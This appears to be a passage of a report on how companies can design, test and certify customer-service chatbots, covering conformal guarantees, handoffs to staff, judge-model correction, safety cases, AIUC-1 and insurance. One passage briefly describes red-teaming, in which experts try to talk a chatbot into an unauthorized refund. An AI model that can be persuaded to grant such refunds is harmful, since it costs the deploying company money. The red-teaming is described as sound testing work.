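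All these guarantees assume that future requests resemble the sample. More precisely, they assume exchangeability, which means that every possible order of the old and new requests is equally likely. A storm that cancels hundreds of flights would break this assumption, because customers would suddenly ask different questions. According to *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026), changing the model, the prompts, the confidence score or the rules for labeling errors can also break it.

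When Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another on which the models made more errors, the error rate exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 cases. Adjusting the threshold as results came in did not help in these cases, though it worked well when conditions changed gradually. That adjustment also requires knowing which replies were wrong, which a deployer doesn't know when failures go undetected. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), some scores that withstood a change of data with one model failed with another.

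*SHIFT-JEV*, a method built for changing data, answered only 38% of requests with one model and 56% with another, and still exceeded its 10% error limit in eight of 54 tests.

The guarantee doesn't include a warning for when its assumption fails, but there may be other signs. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) used a method that normally returns a short list of plausible answers. When the data changed drastically, the list was empty for at least 96% of inputs. A company could watch for empty lists without labeling any data, although a smaller change might be less obvious.

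### Limiting what the chatbot handles and says

The simplest design that needs no detector limits the chatbot to a narrow range of requests. Suppose 60% of the illustrative company's requests are simple, and the chatbot gets 99% of those right and 89% of the rest. If it handles every request, its accuracy is 95%, as before. If it handles only the simple ones, it makes 600 errors instead of 5,000, and the company gains $180,000 instead of losing $500,000, but staff have to handle the other 40,000 conversations.

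Meincke and Terwiesch (2025) point out in *Reimagining Customer Service Journeys with LLMs* that a narrow chatbot is also easier to check. The limit on its scope is firmest when customers pick a subject from a menu, or when the chatbot has no tools for anything else. A model that has to decide which requests are in scope will get some wrong.

A company can also have the model choose from replies that staff have approved. This prevents invented policies and offensive language, but the model can still choose the wrong reply, as Woebot did with a report of abuse. It also can't answer a question that nobody prepared for, so its options should include "none of these", which leads to a handoff.

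Templates are a compromise in which the model can choose a sentence such as "Your refund of ___ will arrive by ___", and ordinary code fills in the amount and date from the booking system. The customer gets correct figures if the model chose the right template and the booking system is up to date.

### Putting policy in ordinary code

Code can apply a refund rule the same way every time, however persuasive the customer is. This prevents the model from forgetting a step or making an exception. But the code will apply the wrong rule if the model gives it wrong information, for example by recording a bereavement trip as a holiday. Staff also have to handle customers who deserve an exception, because the code can't make one.

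Salesforce has moved in this direction with its chatbot platform, Agentforce. In October 2025 it introduced Agent Script, a language for writing fixed procedures such as refund policies (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The Information later reported that executives were telling customers Agentforce sometimes works better when it relies less on language models. "We all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago," said Sanjna Parulekar, a senior vice president, quoted in The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models*. She blamed the models' randomness and their tendency to ignore instructions.

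Salesforce's *In 2025, AI Grew Up — and Learned to Play by the Rules* (2025) describes a design in which the model interprets the request and fixed logic carries out critical actions. Madhav Thattai, chief operating officer of Salesforce AI, gave the reasoning behind this in an interview with Morgan, in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* He denied that the company had lost trust in the models. He said that they are very good at conversation but less consistent as procedures become more complex, and that "90% consistency is not okay" in finance or health care.

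Salesforce is still giving its agents more freedom in other ways. In September 2026 it announced software that lets an agent pursue a goal for weeks, starting with a sales agent. *Salesforce agents gain a runtime that pursues goals over weeks, not chats* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Salesforce did not explain in the announcement how customers decide when such an agent must ask for approval.

So Salesforce still uses its models but has restricted how they act. Its statements are evidence that business customers wanted more control, but they include no failure rates from before and after the change. Salesforce's chief legal officer, Sabastian Niles, said that eliminating hallucinations completely might mean losing some creativity, according to Tech Brew's *How Salesforce is trying to get companies to trust agents* (2025).

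### Limiting the damage from an action

Before canceling a flight, a product can show the customer the flight number, date and refund, and ask them to confirm. This catches misunderstandings and actions the customer never requested. The details should come from the booking system, because a model that has confused two flights may also describe the wrong one. Confirmation doesn't catch a misapplied policy, because customers rarely know the rules. It also adds a step, and people who have to confirm everything soon stop reading, so it is best saved for important changes.

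A cap on refunds reduces the cost of each failure but not the number of failures. If it reduced the example company's average loss per bad reply from $200 to $50, the company could accept bad replies in 10% of conversations instead of 2.5%. Customers with larger claims would have to wait for staff. A cap on the daily total is also useful, because a faulty update could lead the chatbot to approve thousands of refunds just under the individual limit. Caps mainly protect the company, and they don't help a customer whose refund the chatbot wrongly denies.

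A product can make a chatbot's actions reversible. For example, an airline could hold a canceled seat for 24 hours before selling it again, although this would leave it less time to find a buyer. The delay helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time, so the airline should also email the customer a list of changes to the booking. This approach doesn't work for harmful replies, which can't be undone once the user has read them.

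**Starting a new session** after a certain number of messages stops errors in earlier replies from carrying over, and may help with safeguards that weaken in long conversations. But customers have to repeat themselves, and a companion app that ends a session abruptly could hurt someone in distress. Users can also become dependent on a chatbot over many short sessions.

### When the handoff fails

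Many of these designs send difficult cases to staff, so how well they work depends on the handoff. The best evidence comes from *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a field experiment with 647 service workers on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, in August 2024. Just under half of the workers supervised an AI agent that handled standardized requests (less than 10% of chats) and answered the other chats themselves. The other workers had no AI agent.

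Even within this narrow scope, the agent finished only 35% of its 11,069 chats without help. Software handed over 44% because the agent couldn't handle the request and 9% because the customer seemed frustrated. Supervisors took over the remaining 12% on their own initiative. The researchers compared these chats with similar ones that a person had handled from the start.

| Reason for the handoff | Length of chat | Customers who came back about the same issue within a week | Average rating out of 5 |
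|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond the agent's abilities | 19% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Customer seemed frustrated | 41% longer | Up 6 percentage points | Down 0.93 |
| Supervisor's own initiative | About 10% longer | Down 3 points, marginally significant | Down 0.52 |
| No handoff | 65% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.86 |

Staff replied more slowly to the frustrated customers, wrote them fewer messages and offered them fewer solutions. Wang and colleagues think the handoff came too late, when the staff saw little chance of rescuing the conversation. That is plausible, but customers who become angry may also have harder problems, and the matching may not have fully accounted for this.

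Customers gave chats without a handoff much lower ratings but were no more likely to contact the company again. Wang and colleagues suspect that customers disliked the agent's style. Some may also have received poor answers and given up, which would produce the same figures.

The results favor offering customers a person early. A chatbot could do this after one failed attempt instead of waiting for signs of anger, and it should always transfer a customer who asks for a person.

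The summary the chatbot passes to staff can also mislead them. If the model has confused two bookings, its summary may describe the wrong one, and the clerk will start from the same mistake. Staff should get the full conversation and the relevant records as well.

A modest increase in handoffs can make waiting times much longer. Suppose one clerk spends an average of ten minutes on each handoff. In a standard model of a queue with random arrivals, customers wait 40 minutes on average when the clerk is busy 80% of the time. If handoffs rise by 19%, the clerk is busy 95% of the time and the average wait is more than three hours. Larger teams have shorter queues, but their waiting times also rise steeply as they approach full capacity. A company that makes its detector more sensitive therefore has to check whether its staff can handle the extra flags. When no one is available, the chatbot can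 take a message, say when someone will reply and leave the account unchanged.

Staff may also lose practice if they only watch a chatbot and deal with its failures. Wang and colleagues warn that specialized supervisors could lose touch with customers' problems and become emotionally exhausted, though a 17-day experiment couldn't measure either effect. Workers who combined supervision with ordinary chats received slightly higher ratings on those chats, probably because the chatbot had reduced their workload. Another way to keep staff in practice is to reverse the roles, as in an arrangement Meincke and Terwiesch describe where a person writes the replies and the chatbot checks them.

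### Do warnings help users catch errors?

A disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes" appears next to good and bad replies alike, so it can't help users tell them apart. As a detector of bad replies, it would have an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance. At best it makes users more cautious about every reply, as the tutor that always expressed uncertainty did.

*The Cardboard Cockpit and the Apprentice’s Broom*, an opinion piece from Stanford Law School, argues that people associate fluency with knowledge, so a formal disclosure may not correct the false impression that a chatbot's prose creates. It offers no experimental evidence, but its argument is consistent with the study in which confidence labels barely changed people's judgments.

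A general warning may be enough for a chatbot that suggests holiday activities. When more is at stake, a useful warning specifies what to check and where, for example "Confirm the refund deadline on this page before you cancel." A company can attach this to every reply about refund deadlines without detecting which ones are wrong.

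## How can a company show that a chatbot is reliable enough?

A company that has designed its chatbot carefully still doesn't know how often the chatbot fails. To find out, the company can test the chatbot before release, grade a sample of live conversations, or pay an outsider to examine it.

### How much testing does a claim need?

Suppose an airline wants to claim that its chatbot fails in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of n conversations without a failure would be 0.999^n, which drops to 5% at about 3,000 conversations. So 3,000 conversations without a failure support the claim with 95% confidence. After n conversations without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

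| Claim, with 95% confidence | Conversations needed if none fails | If one fails | If none seems to fail, but the grader misses a fifth of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 in 100 fail | 300 | 475 | 375 |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 fail | 3,000 | 4,750 | 3,750 |
| Fewer than 1 in 100,000 fail | 300,000 | 475,000 | 375,000 |

To pass such a test reliably, a chatbot must fail much less often than the claimed limit. One that fails in one conversation in 2,000 has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 conversations without a failure, and one that fails in one in 10,000 has a 74% chance. The company also can't keep repeating the test until the chatbot passes, because a chatbot whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each time and would probably pass at least once in 14 attempts.

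The calculation holds only if the test conversations are a random sample of what users will ask. The result is also only an average across all users. To make the same claim about a group that accounts for 1% of conversations, the airline needs 3,000 conversations from that group, or about 300,000 sampled from all users.

Engineers of critical software met the limits of testing decades ago. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) discussed requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. They calculated that someone who knows only that a program has run for a certain time without failing should give it an even chance of running that long again. Even odds of a billion hours without failure would therefore require a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years. By the same reasoning,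 a chatbot that has handled 3,000 conversations without error would have an even chance of handling the next 3,000 without error, and a company with 100,000 conversations a year has that many in 11 days.

Finding and fixing faults also brings diminishing returns, because the common ones show up first. In one military system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. One remedy they discuss is to design the surrounding system so that the software doesn't have to be so reliable. British nuclear guidelines at the time did not let anyone assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms. A company can similarly limit the losses from a chatbot's mistakes by capping refunds in ordinary code.

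### Why an update weakens earlier evidence

A fix can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to rule this out except to run the changed program for a long time without the fix causing a failure. In ordinary software, engineers can sometimes show that a change affects only one part, but a new model or a reworded prompt can affect any of a chatbot's replies. The airline therefore can't tell which of its 3,000 successful conversations would still succeed.

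The company can rerun its old test conversations after each update, which will reveal some new failures. But if its developers adjusted the prompt until those conversations passed, the chatbot will do better on them than on new ones, so the test needs fresh conversations too.

Frequent updates limit how much reliability a company can demonstrate from live use. If the company with 100,000 conversations a year changes its chatbot every month, each version handles about 8,300. Even with no failures, that supports a claim of at most about one failure in 2,800 conversations. No version would be in use long enough to support a claim of one in 100,000.

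Simulation can supply the missing volume of tests. In a follow-up paper, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that faster computers have made very long tests feasible, but warn that the doubt then shifts to whether the test can tell right results from wrong ones. If a grader never recognizes a certain kind of failure, a million simulated conversations won't reveal it. Littlewood and Strigini also deny having set a fixed limit on how much reliability anyone can demonstrate, because that depends on the system and the evidence available.

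### Estimating a failure rate that nobody reports

Customers complain only about the failures they notice. To estimate how many they miss, the company can check a random sample of live conversations, including those that seemed to end well, against its policies and booking records. Grading thousands of conversations by hand is expensive, so a judge model can grade most of them, but the company then has to correct for the model's mistakes.

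Suppose 2% of conversations fail, and the judge catches 80% of failures but wrongly flags 5% of good conversations. Out of 10,000 conversations, it flags 160 of the 200 failures and 490 of the 9,800 good conversations. The apparent failure rate is 6.5%, more than three times the true rate, and about three quarters of the flags are wrong.

If people have graded enough conversations to measure the judge's detection and false-alarm rates, the company can work backwards:

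true failure rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

= (6.5% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 2%

Statisticians have used this correction since 1978, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form for failure rates. It works only if the judge does better than guessing. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the result becomes unstable when the judge is poor at telling good answers from bad ones, because the correction then divides by a number close to zero.

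Even with a fairly good judge, a small error in measuring its false-alarm rate can change the estimate a lot when failures are rare. If the company measured the false-alarm rate as 4% instead of 5%, it would calculate a failure rate of 3.3%, and if it measured 6%, it would calculate 0.7%. Having the model grade more conversations doesn't help, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out, because the uncertainty comes from the human labels.

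The table shows roughly how many conversations people would have to grade to estimate the 2% rate to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence. It assumes the judge can grade as many conversations as the company likes.

| Method | Conversations graded by people |
|---|---|
| People grade a random sample, without a judge | 3,000 |
| People grade a separate set to measure the judge's error rates | 12,500 |
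| People grade a random sample and use the judge's verdicts to refine the estimate | 2,500 |
| People grade about 380 flagged and 840 unflagged conversations | 1,200 |

Measuring this judge's error rates separately takes four times as much human work as not using the judge at all. The judge is most useful for choosing which conversations people should read. Most of the conversations they grade should still be ones the judge didn't flag, since those contain the failures it missed.

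A separate set of labels can be worth collecting if the company reuses it every month, but reuse works only if the judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose a new version of the chatbot also fails 2% of the time, but its errors are subtler and the judge detects only half of them. The old correction would give a failure rate of 1.2%, and the company would wrongly conclude that the new version was better.

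*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, shows how much a large evaluation can depend on a few labels. A model judged whether two reviewers had made similar points, and the researchers corrected its verdicts on 65,704 pairs using error rates measured on 164 labeled pairs. The false-alarm rate came from three mistakes in 94 pairs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%. The researchers included this uncertainty in their results. They acknowledged that they had not tested their assumption that the error rates applied to pairs of human reviewers, which the labeled set did not contain.

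A judge's overall accuracy is a poor measure of its usefulness. The judge in the example gives the right verdict in 94.7% of conversations, but a judge that approved everything would be right in 98% of them and would never find a failure.

### Testing before and after release

Simulated customers are cheap and let a company test situations that rarely occur in real use. They can also expose mistakes even when nobody has written down the correct answers. Gupta compares the company's records after two wordings of the same request. The records should match, so a difference means that at least one conversation went wrong. The method misses any mistake the chatbot makes with both wordings. Simulations still can't replace a sample of real conversations.

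In expert red-teaming, specialists try to make the chatbot fail, for example by talking it into an unauthorized refund or by playing a user whose distress is easy to miss. One success proves that the chatbot can fail. But if 10 of 200 attempts succeed, that doesn't mean 5% of ordinary conversations fail, because the experts were looking for weak points. If they had only a week and found nothing, that is also weak evidence that the chatbot is reliable. Field testing, in which people use an application in realistic settings, shows more about ordinary use. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, included it in a pilot program for evaluating AI.

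A company can also start by having the chatbot draft replies without sending them, while staff answer the customers. The company can then compare the two sets of replies without exposing customers to the chatbot's mistakes, but the comparison can't show how customers would have responded to the chatbot.

**Staged release** then gives the chatbot a small share of real conversations. If people grade 1,000 of them, they will very probably notice that failures have doubled from 2% to 4%. But they will probably miss a disaster that happens once in 10,000 conversations, because there is a 90% chance that the sample contains none. Each stage must also last long enough for problems to appear. If the chatbot promises refunds within five working days, a three-day trial can't show whether they arrive.

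During a staged release, the company should choose at random which customers get the chatbot and which get staff, then compare how many in each group come back with the same problem. The groups must be large to detect a small difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in repeat contacts from 10% to 11%, the company needs about 15,000 customers in each group. Equal rates would not prove that the chatbot was as accurate as staff, because some failures go unnoticed.

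Complaints are more useful for spotting sudden changes than for measuring the failure rate. If a company estimates from a graded sample that its chatbot fails 2,000 times a year, and it receives 100 complaints about those failures, there are about 20 failures per complaint. Until the next sample, a jump in complaints is a reason to investigate. A lack of complaints is less informative, because an update could replace failures that customers notice with ones they don't.

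Incident reports can help a company find out why a failure went unnoticed. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American startup that certifies AI agents, submitted its *Response to Consultation* to the international Financial Stability Board in July 2026. The response proposes recording each failure's source and consequences, who or what detected it, and how long detection took. It also proposes that companies report near misses, in which a check or luck prevented the harm. If customers discover most of the errors, the company needs to improve its own checks. Incident reports can't provide a failure rate, because they omit failures that nobody noticed.

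### Putting the evidence together in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It comes from industries such as nuclear power and railways. For the airline, the main claim might be that its chatbot wrongly denies a refund in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations about refunds. The argument would then need evidence for several narrower claims:

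- The test conversations represent what customers ask about refunds.
- The grader catches at least 80% of wrong denials.
- The grader found no failure in 3,750 conversations with the current version.
- The airline will notice if customers' questions change, and will repeat the test after any update.

Writing these assumptions down lets a critic challenge the weakest one. Littlewood and Strigini describe a cautious way to allow for doubt about an assumption, which is to count every case where it doesn't hold as a failure. Suppose the tests support a limit of 0.1% on the failure rate, but 1% of live conversations concern subjects the tests left out. If the airline counts all of those as failures, the overall limit rises to about 1.1%. The untested 1% then adds ten times as much to the limit as everything the airline tested, so broadening the test would help more than lengthening it.

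A safety case can still persuade people more than it should, because the company that wants to release the chatbot usually writes it. For high-risk uses, AIUC recommends that people independent of the developers review the evidence, and that they assess both the model and the deployed chatbot, with its tools, permissions and data. The review would also specify which changes require a new assessment, including changes to the model, prompts, documents the chatbot searches or customers it serves.

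### Which standards set a number?

A few fields set numerical targets. According to Rabanser and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The main AI standards mostly specify processes rather than numerical targets.

| Standard | What it covers | Maximum failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's generative AI profile | Voluntary advice on finding, measuring and managing risks, including false statements | None; each organization decides what it can tolerate |
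| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organization manages AI, including risk assessment, monitoring and internal audits | None |
| AIUC-1 | Controls for a particular AI agent, with outside tests at least every three months | None in its published requirements |

ISO/IEC 42001 certification covers an organization's management system, not the accuracy of its chatbot. NIST's 2024 profile is guidance and has no certificate. Drata's *New Framework Support* (2026) states that neither ISO 42001 nor NIST's broader risk framework provides technical testing by itself. Drata has an interest in that comparison because it sells compliance software that supports AIUC-1, but the description is fair.

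AIUC-1 comes closest to testing the product. AIUC's July 2026 requirements include safeguards against hallucinations, limits on what agents can do with their tools, and a plan for hallucinations that cost customers a lot of money. According to myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, a copy of one entry in the standard, the hallucination test is mandatory for agents that produce text or speech. The evidence is a report on the test's methods, its findings and the company's response. AIUC reviews the results and could refuse a certificate, but the requirement sets no minimum score, so a buyer can't learn from it how many hallucinations are too many.

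The requirements contain only one performance figure, a 10% rise or fall in test results, given as an example of a change that should need formal approval. The illustrative company's chatbot could drop from 95% to 90% accuracy, doubling its bad replies, without reaching that threshold. Changing the model or substantially changing its prompt needs approval whatever the effect. The standard makes it optional to flag high-risk replies for human review and to let users intervene in real time, although these are its most relevant parts for a chatbot that works alone.

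The Australian government's *Statement 28* similarly requires agencies to stress-test the reliability of an AI system's output over an extended period, including unusual cases and extreme conditions, but it sets no target rate. BSI, the British standards body, sells tests of a company's own deployed language model against "clearly defined, measurable criteria". Such a test could check a numerical claim if the company and the tester agree on a number and a large enough sample.

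A standard could require each company to publish its own limit on failures and the size of the sample behind it, so that buyers could compare products. A single threshold for all chatbots would make little sense, since some failures do far more harm than others.

### Do certified products fail less?

AIUC's submission does not compare the failure rates of certified and uncertified products. The company launched AIUC-1 only in 2025, so it has had little time to collect such data. Experience with older standards gives no reason to assume that certified products fail less often. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that after two decades there was still little hard evidence that the practices in software safety standards worked.

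The number of tests behind a certificate can sound more impressive than it is. KPMG (2026) announced that its aIQ Capture platform had earned AIUC-1 certification after more than 900 technical tests. If 900 tests were a random sample of ordinary use and the platform had passed them all, they would support a failure rate below about one in 300. ElevenLabs reports 5,835 tests of its voice agents in 14 risk categories, an average of 417 per category. On the same assumptions, that would support a failure rate below about one in 140 in each category. These tests include deliberate attacks and risky subjects, so they are better evidence of how an agent handles difficult conversations than of how often ordinary customers get a wrong answer.

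To find out whether certification helps, researchers could grade random samples of live conversations from certified and uncertified products without knowing which were which. They would also need samples from before certification, because careful companies may be more likely to apply.

AIUC doesn't claim that a certificate guarantees safety or replaces checking a product in its actual setting. It warns that relying on a few assessors or test methods could create "correlated false confidence". AIUC wrote the standard, runs the technical tests and issues the certificates, while accredited outside auditors assess the controls. It discloses its commercial interest in this kind of assurance. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that in October 2026 AIUC announced a joint certification with the AICPA, the American accountants' institute. Involving the AICPA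 may reduce the dependence on AIUC, but it doesn't show that certified products fail less often.

### Can a company insure against its chatbot's mistakes?

A company's existing insurance may not cover a chatbot's mistakes, though many companies may assume it does. Recamara (2026), in *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies*, reports that standard forms excluding generative AI from general liability policies have been available since January. The forms come from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which is unrelated to ISO/IEC 42001. By September, thousands of US policies carried the exclusion, according to Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*.

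General liability insurance mainly covers injury, property damage and harms such as defamation, so the exclusion matters most for a chatbot that gives dangerous advice or falsely accuses someone. If a customer loses money because of a wrong answer, the claim would more likely fall under errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in professional services. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that exclusions are spreading there too.

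Other policies don't mention AI, which can lead to disputes over whether they cover it. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a split market with no clear standard. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, wants a more nuanced approach and said a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

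Companies can also buy specialist insurance. ElevenLabs says its certification made insurance available for the AI agents its customers deploy. An insurer that pays for failures has a reason to demand good tests, and could charge less for a chatbot with a refund cap or a low failure rate in a graded sample.

That incentive is weaker for undetected failures because an insurer, like the company itself, pays only when a customer notices the mistake and files a claim. A chatbot would also look safer in claims records if its mistakes became harder to notice.

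Insurers also have to consider that many claims could arrive at once. Insurance works best when losses are mostly independent, as with house fires in different cities. If hundreds of insured companies use the same model, one faulty update could cause failures at all of them on the same day. AIUC suggests that financial institutions and their regulators track how many businesses depend on the same model or agent platform. An insurer could use this information to limit how much it covers for any one model.
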